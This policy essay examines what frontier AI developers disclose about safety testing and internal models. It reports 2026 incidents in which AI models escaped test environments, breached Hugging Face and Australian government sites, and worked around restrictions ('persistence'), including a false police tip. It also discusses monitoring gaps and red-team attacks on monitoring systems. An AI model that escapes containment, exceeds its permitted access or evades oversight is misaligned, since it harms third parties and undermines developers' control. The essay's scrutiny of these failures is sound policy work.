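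Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, allow much fuller testing. Researchers can train away a model's refusals, inspect its inner workings and try as many attacks as they like without risking an account ban. They can also repeat a test years later on exactly the same model, whereas a company may change a model it hosts online at any time. Outside testing matters because some developers of open models have published very little about their own safety testing. Bowen and colleagues found only basic tests of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, run with safeguards in place, and no reported safety evaluation of DeepSeek's R1.

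If outsiders discover a dangerous ability in an open-weight model, however, nobody can recall the copies. Attackers can remove the safeguards as easily as researchers can, and the developer cannot cut off their access. A consultant in Mali used Claude to help build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards, but the finished system ran on local models. Anthropic closed the account, which ended the engineering help but did not affect the system already in use. Open weights make testing after release much better, but they also make testing before release more important.

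### Which risks public use reveals

Public use provides good evidence about everyday misbehaviour, such as flattery, invented facts, bad advice and careless actions by coding agents. These failures are common enough for users to encounter, and the people affected usually have no reason to hide them. Outsiders can often reproduce them too. A company could not keep them secret for long, even if it published nothing about them.

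Coding ability is also easy to observe because customers pay for it and safeguards rarely block it. Common hacking skills, such as finding flaws in source code or writing simple malware, are easy to observe too, and people have demonstrated them with released models many times. Misuse reports add evidence from real attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025), for example, described a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware made with AI.

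Public use of a released model is poor evidence of whether it could help with biological weapons. Safeguards block the most relevant requests, a responsible researcher cannot carry out the full task, and successful misuse may go undetected until it causes a disaster. Outsiders can still learn something by asking harmless questions about virology or chemistry, but an attacker needs more than knowledge. A long period without a known attack is also weak reassurance, since few people would attempt one and a model could become capable of helping long before anyone tried.

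Rare failures and deliberate misuse are similarly hard for outsiders to judge, whatever the subject, because thousands of unsuccessful attempts cannot prove that a determined attacker would also fail.

Models' advanced hacking ability has become harder for the public to assess. When companies sold their best models with light restrictions, outsiders could measure this skill much as they measured coding. Now they must rely on the company's figures and on reports from vetted customers. For example, Mozilla, which works closely with Anthropic to find flaws in Firefox, said in Help Net Security that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its predecessor's results, but an independent researcher with a Fable account cannot check this claim.

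## Models the public cannot use: internal deployment and test incidents

Someone with a Fable account can test part of what Anthropic sells, but nobody outside a developer can test a model that the company keeps for its own use, and most people do not know that such a model exists. Developers use these models to write code and carry out AI research, and they experiment with others that they never plan to sell. Some serious harms could occur before a model's release, so outsiders cannot just wait for the system card.

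### Harms that can come before release

METR's January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* explains why testing an AI model before its release is not enough. Manufacturers test cars, toys and medical devices before selling them because the main danger is to the customer, but a powerful model can endanger people who have never used it while it is still inside the company.

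One danger is theft, and tests before release would do little to prevent harm from a stolen model. METR also points out that training a model is harder to undo than releasing it. A company can switch off public access, but without strong security the model remains dangerous as long as a copy exists.

An employee could also misuse the model. METR doubts that society wants a few people to decide in secret how to use very powerful systems. It cited no actual case, but safeguards that apply to customers do not always cover people working for a developer. For eleven months, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not cover its contractors.

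The model could also cause harm by itself. During training or internal use, it might sabotage research, copy itself to outside computers or persuade people to help it. A test just before release would come too late to prevent any of this.

METR still thought that companies should test models before release, but it also wanted them to test for dangerous capabilities earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use, and to forecast their next models' capabilities. It also called for monitoring of internal use, protection for whistleblowers, and published policies on how a company would disclose dangerous capabilities. METR noted that laboratories handling dangerous pathogens need strict security long before anyone uses the results of their work.

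METR accepted that secrecy offers some protection, because thieves are less likely to go after a model they have never heard of. That protection is probably weakest against foreign intelligence services, which would look for unannounced models anyway. Secrecy also gives the public less time to prepare. METR's example was an image generator without restrictions. People who know that one exists can be suspicious of realistic pictures they might otherwise believe.

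### What developers could disclose about internal use

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 questions for developers to answer. The questions cover any model that does work affecting AI development, such as writing training code, producing training data or evaluating other models, even if the public can also use it. Most earlier definitions of internal deployment covered only models that nobody outside the company could use. The broader definition is sensible because a company may give a released model more access and less supervision than any customer would.

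The table groups their questions by subject, with the benefits and risks they see in answering them.

| Subject | What the developer would disclose | Benefit | Risk | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones and where their abilities differ; scores on a few tests of AI research skill; the share of internal computing they use | Outsiders can estimate the danger and see how fast AI is progressing inside the company | Rivals learn about the company's strategy and may speed up their own work; regular testing is a burden | Tell regulators first and the public after a short delay; publish rounded figures |
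| Usage | What work the models do, how long they run without human direction, and how many changes to the training process human experts review | Outsiders can see where an accident would do most damage | Rivals learn the company's methods; admitting to little human oversight attracts criticism | Publish a summary and give trusted outsiders the details |
| Safeguards | What monitoring and controls exist, how the company has tried to defeat them, and how the models score on tests of misaligned behaviour | Outsiders gain assurance, and experts can find weaknesses | Attackers, or the models themselves, could use the details to evade the safeguards | Describe training methods openly but share details of monitoring in confidence |
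| Governance | Prohibited uses, who has access, rules for staff, which behaviours the company watches for, and how it reviews its rules | Outsiders can judge whether the company has prepared for the main dangers | The company may avoid examining itself closely, or excuse weak rules by pointing to a rival's | Publish a summary and allow confidential outside reviews |

Outside experts can find weaknesses in safeguards. Charnock and colleagues give the example of David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Companies have also published some of this information without obvious harm. OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents, and Anthropic has reported that Mythos Preview made its staff about four times as productive on average.

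It is harder to manage the risk that companies will avoid examining themselves, which Polinsky and Shavell's model also predicts. Confidential reports reduce the embarrassment, but a regulator may still object to what it reads. Charnock and colleagues reply that companies benefit from finding dangerous practices before they cause an accident. That is true, but it has not always been enough to make them look.

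If a company will not answer every question, they would have it start with four: which worrying behaviours it monitors and how it would respond to them, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models, what safeguards the internal models have, and what share of changes to its training process human experts review. They would prefer these answers in a separate report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change in how the company uses its models. A system card appears only when the company releases something, and may leave out internal work unrelated to that release.

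Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify such a report, but they think companies have little reason to mislead because a written record could later count against them. That deterrent works only if contrary evidence becomes public. Any customer might find such evidence by using a released model, but with an internal model it may emerge only through a whistleblower or an accident.

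### What the public knew about the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment during hacking tests and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The table compares what OpenAI and the public knew at each stage. It draws mainly on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* and Forlini's Fortune article.

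| Date (2026) | What happened | What the public knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team inside OpenAI saw agents communicating and using the internet in ways their restrictions should have prevented | Nothing |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided that the test could continue | Nothing |
| July 5 | OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage; it later made repairs and resumed hacking tests | Nothing |
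| July 11–13 | The models broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | An AI system had attacked the company, but nobody knew whose |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data | No change |
| July 20 | OpenAI found that its own models were responsible | No change |
| July 21 | OpenAI announced this | OpenAI's models had carried out the attack, including one it had not released |
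| July 29 | Hugging Face published a technical report | How the attack looked from the victim's side |
| August 26 | OpenAI and the outside reviewers published their reports | Most of the history since May |

The public therefore heard nothing for about seven weeks after the first signs. OpenAI has since accepted that it should have responded earlier to some of those signs. But it could hardly have given the public a full warning in early July, because the leaders handling the security incident did not know about the agents' communications or understand their significance. A company required to publish can disclose only what the people writing the report know, and in a large company they may not hear about another team's discovery.

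Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) also shows how little a victim can learn about an unreleased model. The company used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack and could reconstruct much of what the attacker did, but it could not identify the model. It considered a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated and an open-weight model without restrictions, but the model mainly responsible was neither.

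OpenAI announced its role on July 21, only a day after it found the link, but the announcement was easy to misread. OpenAI (2026) stated that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. Its monitoring did raise an alert, but on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack.

The announcement also referred to "an even more capable pre-release model", which suggested that OpenAI planned to release it. A week later, OpenAI clarified that the model was an experimental prototype it had never intended to release. This matters for disclosure because the 2023 White House commitments would not have covered such a prototype.

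More detail came slowly. On July 24, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had avoided reporters' questions because the investigation was continuing. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face published its 23-page report on July 29 alongside a seven-point update from OpenAI. OpenAI's full report took another four weeks. That is a reasonable time for a complex investigation, but the company was developing stronger models throughout.

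The public learned what this unreleased model could do because Hugging Face detected an attack on its own systems and disclosed it before OpenAI did. The attack was unusually good evidence of the model's capability, since Hugging Face had real defences and could check much of OpenAI's account against its own records. But nobody can rely on accidents to provide such evidence before harm occurs.

It was also partly luck that outsiders had anything to notice. Between July 13 and July 19, the models went further into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. If they had attacked only those systems, no outside company would have had a reason to issue a notice.

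After the attack became public, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states asked the company to preserve its documents. Officials can use these powers only after they know there is something to investigate.

OpenAI did disclose another incident at about the same time without waiting for a victim to complain publicly. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published on July 20, explained that limited internal use of a model had revealed new kinds of failure that pre-release tests had missed, and that the company had paused access to the model as a result. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, the model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub. This is evidence that companies sometimes report embarrassing incidents voluntarily, and that internal use can reveal dangers that no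 pre-release report would contain.

### Whether regular reports would have given a warning

A report of the kind Charnock and colleagues propose might have revealed before the attack that OpenAI had an internal model better at hacking than its public ones, and that its monitoring had a gap. OpenAI's systems for checking models' written reasoning for signs of trouble covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the hacking tests. The company now estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

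But the report might easily have omitted the prototype, because Charnock and colleagues ask about models that do important work for the company, and this one was taking a test. A useful definition would have to include models under development that can run code or reach other computers, whether or not anyone uses them for work.

Timing would also have been a problem. OpenAI began training the new research models during May and June, and the attack came in July, so a report due every 90 days could have come out after the attack. The extra report after a significant change would help only if the company recognised the change, and OpenAI's staff saw warning signs but did not understand how serious they were.

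### Claude Mythos in April 2026

Anthropic had shown a few months earlier that a company can describe a dangerous model before the public can use it. In April 2026 it published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to a limited group of partners. The card included detailed test results and disclosed a large jump in hacking ability. On April 7, Anthropic also published an *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the danger that the model might act against its developer's intentions.

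This was much better coverage than the 2023 commitments required. Security staff elsewhere could begin preparing for attacks by similar models, even though they could not try this one. Anthropic's partners and the wider public received the warning before general release.

Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic's staff used Mythos widely during the later stages of its development. Before allowing this, Anthropic spent 24 hours testing whether the model would misbehave. This follows METR's advice to test before widespread internal use, but it is much shorter than the 20 business days that the EU's code suggests for outside evaluators. The public could not comment on whether one day was enough until after the internal use had happened.

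Outsiders also had to take much of the account on trust. Three days after publishing the risk update, Anthropic revised it to clarify that its staff had tried to defeat one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, but the original wording described an internal system, so nobody could have found the problem by using the model.

The Mythos card shows that early disclosure is practical. But there are buyers for hacking skill, so the card gives little reason to expect a company to disclose early when its internal model has a dangerous ability that nobody wants to buy.

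### Incidents that developers found weeks later

OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face led other companies to search their own records. Nine days later, on July 30, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 records from its hacking tests, and the models involved included Mythos 5 and an internal research model, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Meta disclosed its own incident in the following weeks.

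OpenAI's wider review found an earlier case in Australia. On June 18, an experimental internal model searching for statistics on medicine spending accessed non-public files on a government Medicare site. Models also entered the systems of three other Australian agencies without permission. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that its models had seen individual patients' records.

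OpenAI identified the breach in mid-August. About ten days later it published its long account of the Hugging Face attack, but it did not tell the Australian government about the breach for another two weeks, until September 10, when it wrote to a publicly listed email address (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on September 24. Four days later, OpenAI published *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), in which it apologised for both the breach and its response.

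At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, conceded that it was "better to inform, even with partial information". He also said the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

Anthropic had a similar, though much less serious, problem in Philadelphia. On July 18, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited it from sending forms. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives.

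Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The police then announced it first, when Anthropic was about to publish its report, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

| Incident | Time before the developer discovered it | Further time before it told those affected | Who told the public first |
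|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | About 9 days | About a day | Hugging Face |
| Australian Medicare site | About 8 weeks | About 4 weeks | The prime minister |
| Philadelphia police site | About 10 weeks | 9 days | The police |

In all three cases the affected organisation made the first public statement, but only Hugging Face had detected the problem by itself. The Philadelphia police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them, so their statement depended on the company's willingness to inform them.

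The delays also had different causes. In Australia, OpenAI waited four weeks after discovering the breach, and a strict reporting deadline could have shortened that wait. In Philadelphia, most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. Shortening those ten weeks would have required better monitoring, because a deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would not yet have applied. The tip did no great harm, but the same delay could have been serious if the model had done something worse.

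Besides the false tip, Anthropic's report of October 9 described a model that submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before that step. Anthropic classed most of the behaviour as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task. The company informed the agencies involved and briefed the White House, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The report gave the public information about internal tests that no customer could have obtained, but much of it was months old. It also revealed more about Anthropic's supervision than about hidden capabilities, since Haiku 4.5 was already on sale.

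### OpenAI's pause and restart

In late September 2026, OpenAI announced that it was pausing the training of its most advanced models. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, an agent in a supposedly offline training environment had reached an outside chatbot over the internet. No outside victim had forced OpenAI to disclose this, and the public could not use the models involved. Outsiders learned of the decision within days or weeks, much sooner than Australia's government learned of the Medicare breach.

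OpenAI was less open about the restart. It resumed training on October 1 but revealed this only on October 23, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. For about three weeks, people who relied on the company's earlier announcement would have thought training was still on hold. By the time OpenAI corrected that impression, they had missed the chance to ask what had changed or argue for a longer pause.

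The later explanation did include unflattering details. OpenAI had kept some internet connections for functions such as logging, and its own testing agents found vulnerabilities in almost every service that provided them. It responded by cutting off live internet access during frontier training. The company said it would restore broader access once its safeguards had improved enough, but it did not say what would count as enough. Outsiders therefore cannot tell in advance whether reconnecting the models would meet the company's own standard.

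OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, describes a system closer to the one METR had recommended. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before release. OpenAI also monitors all internal use in which models have tools, and has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards. The company now treats internal use as a separate source of risk, but the public still learns about its decisions only when OpenAI chooses to describe them.

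### Incidents nobody has counted

These disclosures are a poor basis for estimating how often models misbehave inside companies, because nobody can count the incidents that developers have missed or kept to themselves. Anthropic's three incidents in more than 141,000 records, for example, work out at about one in 47,000, but that figure covers only what its review found in one kind of test at one company.

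An increase in disclosures is also hard to interpret. Suppose a company has 20 incidents in a year, notices five at the time and reports those five. If it later searches its records, then finds and reports another ten, the public count triples even though its models have behaved no worse. The many disclosures since July 2026 may reflect more capable models, more thorough searches or both.

Known incidents are also an unrepresentative sample. Most of the cases above involved another organisation's website or computers, so someone outside the company could have noticed or needed to be told. A model that sabotaged an experiment or bypassed a restriction on its developer's own network might leave no evidence outside the company. Theft and misuse by staff could be just as hard to detect, because the people responsible would try to hide them.

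A developer that has disclosed no incidents may have had none, may not have looked for any, or may have chosen not to disclose them. Readers could more easily tell which is true if every developer published which tests and internal uses it had searched, the period covered, and the method used, even when it found nothing. OpenAI has told Australia's parliament that it is reviewing tests back to November 2025, which at least gives outsiders a starting date for judging its findings.

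## What laws require to be published, and the dispute over requiring more

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require frontier developers to disclose something about the dangers of their models. None of these laws requires a company to publish its full test results. The public gets summaries, while governments receive further information in confidence, including most of what developers must report about the models they use internally.

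California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, as do parts of Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315). The EU's AI Act sets general duties for the most powerful models, and a code of practice describes one way to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must meet the duties either way.

### What each law makes public

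The three state laws share most of their wording. All three cover companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, but their main duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only seven basic items about a new model, such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions.

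The table shows what the laws and the EU code require of large developers. It is based on AGORA's copy of *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the Future of Life Institute's copy of the EU code's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The information on EU penalties comes from KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

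| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must be public | A safety framework; with each new or substantially modified model, summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report every year | Summaries of the framework and model report, but only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks |
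| What goes to government in confidence | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months; critical incidents within 15 days | The same summaries; critical incidents within 72 hours | The same summaries; critical incidents within 72 hours | The full model report; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days |
| Who checks | The attorney general can sue | The attorney general can sue; a new state office administers the law | An independent auditor every year; the attorney general can sue | The European Commission's AI Office |
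| Are unreleased models covered? | Yes, but the state keeps the summaries confidential | Yes, but the state keeps the summaries confidential | Yes, but the state keeps the summaries confidential | Partly: risk assessment starts during development, but the model report is due only when the model reaches the market |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

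Guides to these laws are not always reliable. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, for example, states that all frontier developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments, but the statute requires this only of large ones. The guide also says the law's whistleblower protections cover contractors, but legislators had removed contractors from the bill.

Guides to New York's law can also be out of date. The governor signed a first version in December 2025, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) described it as requiring a published audit every year. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed an amended version on March 27, 2026. The amended text closely follows California's law and contains no audit requirement, but it lets the new state office consider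 additional publication requirements, so New York could ask for more without passing another law.

Illinois is introducing its law in stages. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the duties to register with the state and protect whistleblowers begin in 2027, and the framework and audit duties in 2028. The statute sets no later date for the reports that accompany new models, so those appear to begin in 2027 too.

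### What a legal summary can leave out

The state laws require summaries only for "catastrophic risk", which they define narrowly. A risk qualifies only if the model is likely enough to contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or a model escaping the control of its developer or user.

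The definition of the second kind of conduct leaves a gap. If a criminal closely directs a model during a cyberattack, a developer could argue that the attack had human oversight and so fell outside the definition. The summaries might then omit tests of how much a model helps human hackers. Developers' own frameworks often cover this danger anyway, but the public then depends on developers choosing to cover it.

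The state laws require a company's summary to include its test results, but they do not require the company to say which version of the model it tested, how many attempts it allowed or what tools it provided. Meta's misleadingly low hacking scores from 2024 could therefore have appeared in a lawful summary.

The EU code requires much more of this information, but signatories send it to the AI Office. Under the code's safety chapter, they must explain how they ran and scored each relevant test and how they brought out the model's abilities. They must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. They must also compare the risks when safeguards are in place with the risks when the model's abilities are fully brought out, much as Bowen and colleagues had wanted.

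Signatories must also tell the AI Office why they consider the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make that reasoning fail. The code thus requires information that Reed and colleagues found missing from every company report they read, but the public may never see the document that contains it.

The code requires a public summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and sets no separate deadline for publishing it. Companies may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. A company does not have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model, so the public may not be able to find out why the company considers the two models comparable.

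### When a company's promises become enforceable

The state laws made one large change to the voluntary system by requiring large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. The attorney general can seek a penalty if they do not. In August 2025, xAI released a model whose dishonesty score exceeded the limit in its own framework. A large developer that now broke a comparable limit in a framework required by SB 53 could face a penalty of up to $1 million.

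California also requires large developers to publish their summaries by the day they release a model. Google's delay in publishing its safety results for Gemini 2.5 Pro would be much harder to defend under this rule. An update triggers the duty only if the company has "substantially modified" the model, and the company's own framework describes how it decides that. Google's Deep Think update of February 2026 shows how important that decision can be.

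Large developers can still change the promises in their frameworks, but they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. This rule would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its commitment to pause, but it would have required developers to justify changes like the unexplained ones Google and xAI made in 2025.

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by making a weaker one. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) notes that the bill sets no particular standards for these documents and requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A developer with a vague framework may therefore face less legal risk than one that sets a clear limit, which gives lawyers a reason to prefer wording such as xAI's "may publish".

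All three state laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. In Grossman's model, such a ban would be enough by itself to get sellers to disclose, because buyers punish silence. Readers of AI safety reports are less able to do so, so the ban works better alongside a duty to publish.

### How California kept internal risk assessments confidential

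An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to publish risk assessments for models they used internally. Legislators replaced this with a requirement to send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to a September 2025 committee analysis. They made this and several other changes to address opponents' concerns.

Legislators also weakened the bill by dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Anthropic supported the final bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and groups including the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless legislators amended it further.

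Anthropic had already published a proposal, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, in July 2025. The proposal called for a law requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and system cards, banning false statements about compliance, and protecting whistleblowers. SB 53 has all of these elements, so a leading developer was willing to accept a legal duty to publish some safety information. But Anthropic was already publishing much of what it proposed, so the duty would have required less change from it than from a company that published very little.

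California's confidential summaries still give the state information that no customer could discover. A company must send them every three months by default, even if it releases nothing. But it may choose a different "reasonable" schedule by writing to the state, while New York's office must agree to any alternative. The company also has to summarize only "any assessment" it has made, so if it tests its internal models less, it has less to report. Polinsky and Shavell's theory that disclosure duties discourage testing therefore applies to confidential reports too.

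The state laws treat a limited release as a release. Under them, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to an outside party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving a group of business partners access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, would therefore probably trigger the public report. Giving a model to METR for testing would not, and neither would use by the company's own staff.

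Signatories to the EU code agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, but the full model report is due only when the model reaches the market. A prototype that a company never sells, such as the main model in the Hugging Face attack, might therefore never have its own report.

The AI Office could still learn something about unreleased models from reports on released ones. A signatory must describe how it plans to develop a model over the next six months and how the resulting models' capabilities may differ. It must also normally update the reports on its most capable marketed models at least every six months. This gives regulators some warning, but a developer can release several new models in six months.

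### Which incidents companies must report

The state laws would probably have required little reporting of the incidents that came to light in 2026. They recognise four types of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
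- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face attack does not clearly fit any of the first three categories. It might fit the fourth if the models deceived OpenAI in the required way and the hacking test was not designed to elicit deception. OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare site and Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police seem even less likely to qualify. California's legislators limited some of these categories to incidents that cause actual harm, which makes the law less useful as an early warning.

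The EU code has broader categories and shorter deadlines. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack a day after discovering it, so the five-day rule would not have sped up that disclosure. A similar Australian rule that covered the Medicare breach could have given the government notice about three weeks sooner.

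None of these rules requires the company to notify the organisation its model attacked, although privacy and cybersecurity laws may. These rules also give the public very little information about individual incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report from January 2027, but it will contain only anonymous, combined information. New York's reports begin in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

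### The first enforcement

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these parts of the AI Act on August 2, 2026. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that by August 26 the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The requests were its first regulatory step under the Act.

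In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models had attacked other organisations. According to KultureGeek, it wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected European companies, and how the two developers had changed their risk assessments. It received their replies on November 24.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. Its sources were unnamed people familiar with the matter, and a spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, gave the same account two days later.

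The legal question is whether the Act covers accidents during internal tests. The Act exempts some research before a product reaches the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disputed the Act's scope. People who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. KultureGeek cites Article 55, which requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks from developing them, and to report serious incidents.

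The outcome will affect other companies too. If the exemption covers such tests, the EU's rules could fail to apply during much of the most dangerous period in a model's development. If it does not, the Commission could obtain information about unreleased models that no outside tester has seen. The public might not see that information, because the requests and replies are confidential, and much of what is known about their contents comes from unnamed sources.

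The EU's penalties are also much larger than those in the American states. For a company with annual turnover of €10 billion, the maximum EU fine would be €300 million. California could seek at most $1 million for each violation, which might cost such a company less than delaying a major release by a day. A public finding that the company had broken the law could still hurt its reputation, but when The Midas Project complained about GPT-5.3-Codex, California's attorney general would not confirm whether there was an investigation.

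### Federal policy

In July 2026, Davis Wright Tremaine described the three state laws together as a de facto national standard, because developers sell the same models across the country. Federal policy has emphasized government access more than publication. A June 2026 order dealt with early government access to models, and the White House's voluntary testing framework was still secret in September. Early access can help officials prepare for a dangerous capability, but it informs the public only if someone releases the results.

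Proposed federal laws include the FRONTIER Act and a draft called the Great American AI Act. The effect of any such law on public disclosure would depend mainly on whether it added to state requirements or replaced them. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. A federal law that overrode state requirements and relied on confidential testing could therefore leave the public with less information than it has now.

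California and New York can let companies meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule, but the companies must still publish frameworks and summaries. Illinois could treat a company as complying with its whole law if the company follows a federal scheme that includes equivalent incident reporting and independent audits. The conditions for approving such a scheme do not expressly require it to make companies publish anything.

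### Dangerous details and trade secrets

The most serious objection to required publication is that some results would help attackers. The December 2026 *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, for example, said the companies had restricted access to findings about weaknesses in cryptography and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. The companies had told the government about the weaknesses, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public.

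A law that forced the companies to publish the methods would have been reckless. But they still told the public that they had made such findings and described, in general terms, what they were doing about them. A publication rule could require the same. A company would have to disclose that a model had reached a dangerous level of ability, but not how to use that ability.

Even a general statement can show attackers where to look. It is also hard to check, since outsiders would have to see the weaknesses to judge whether they pose an immediate threat. In such cases a confidential report is necessary, and a public summary can include only the report's existence and the government's or company's conclusions.

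The state laws already let companies redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A company that does so must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the original for five years. The right to redact answers most of the objection that publication would give away valuable secrets. Some results also reveal little of commercial value. A competitor would learn little about how to build a model from its score on a virology test, for example.

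The redaction rules create the opposite problem, because the company decides what to remove and has a commercial interest in that choice. California does not require anyone outside the company to compare the redacted version with the original. Illinois's auditor will be able to read the originals, which should discourage excessive redaction. The EU's AI Office receives model reports without redactions, except where national security law requires them. Under either approach, someone without the company's commercial interest could notice if it had removed bad news as a trade secret.

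### Small firms and compelled speech

Matt Perault of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has argued that disclosure mandates could burden small companies and violate the US Constitution by compelling speech. Small companies have fewer lawyers and safety staff, so the same report can cost them a larger share of their budget. A complicated law might also protect the largest developers from new competitors.

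The state laws do not apply the same duties to everyone, though this is a good argument against laws that would. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model has no duties unless it does enough further training to become a frontier developer itself. A company that trains a frontier model but earns less than $500 million must publish only the seven basic items. The EU code also lets small and medium-sized companies provide less detail.

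Under the revenue threshold, a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but almost no sales could train a very capable model without having to publish any risk assessment. Anthropic's 2025 proposal suggested spending on research or equipment as another way to identify the largest developers, which would cover such a laboratory and still exclude most start-ups.

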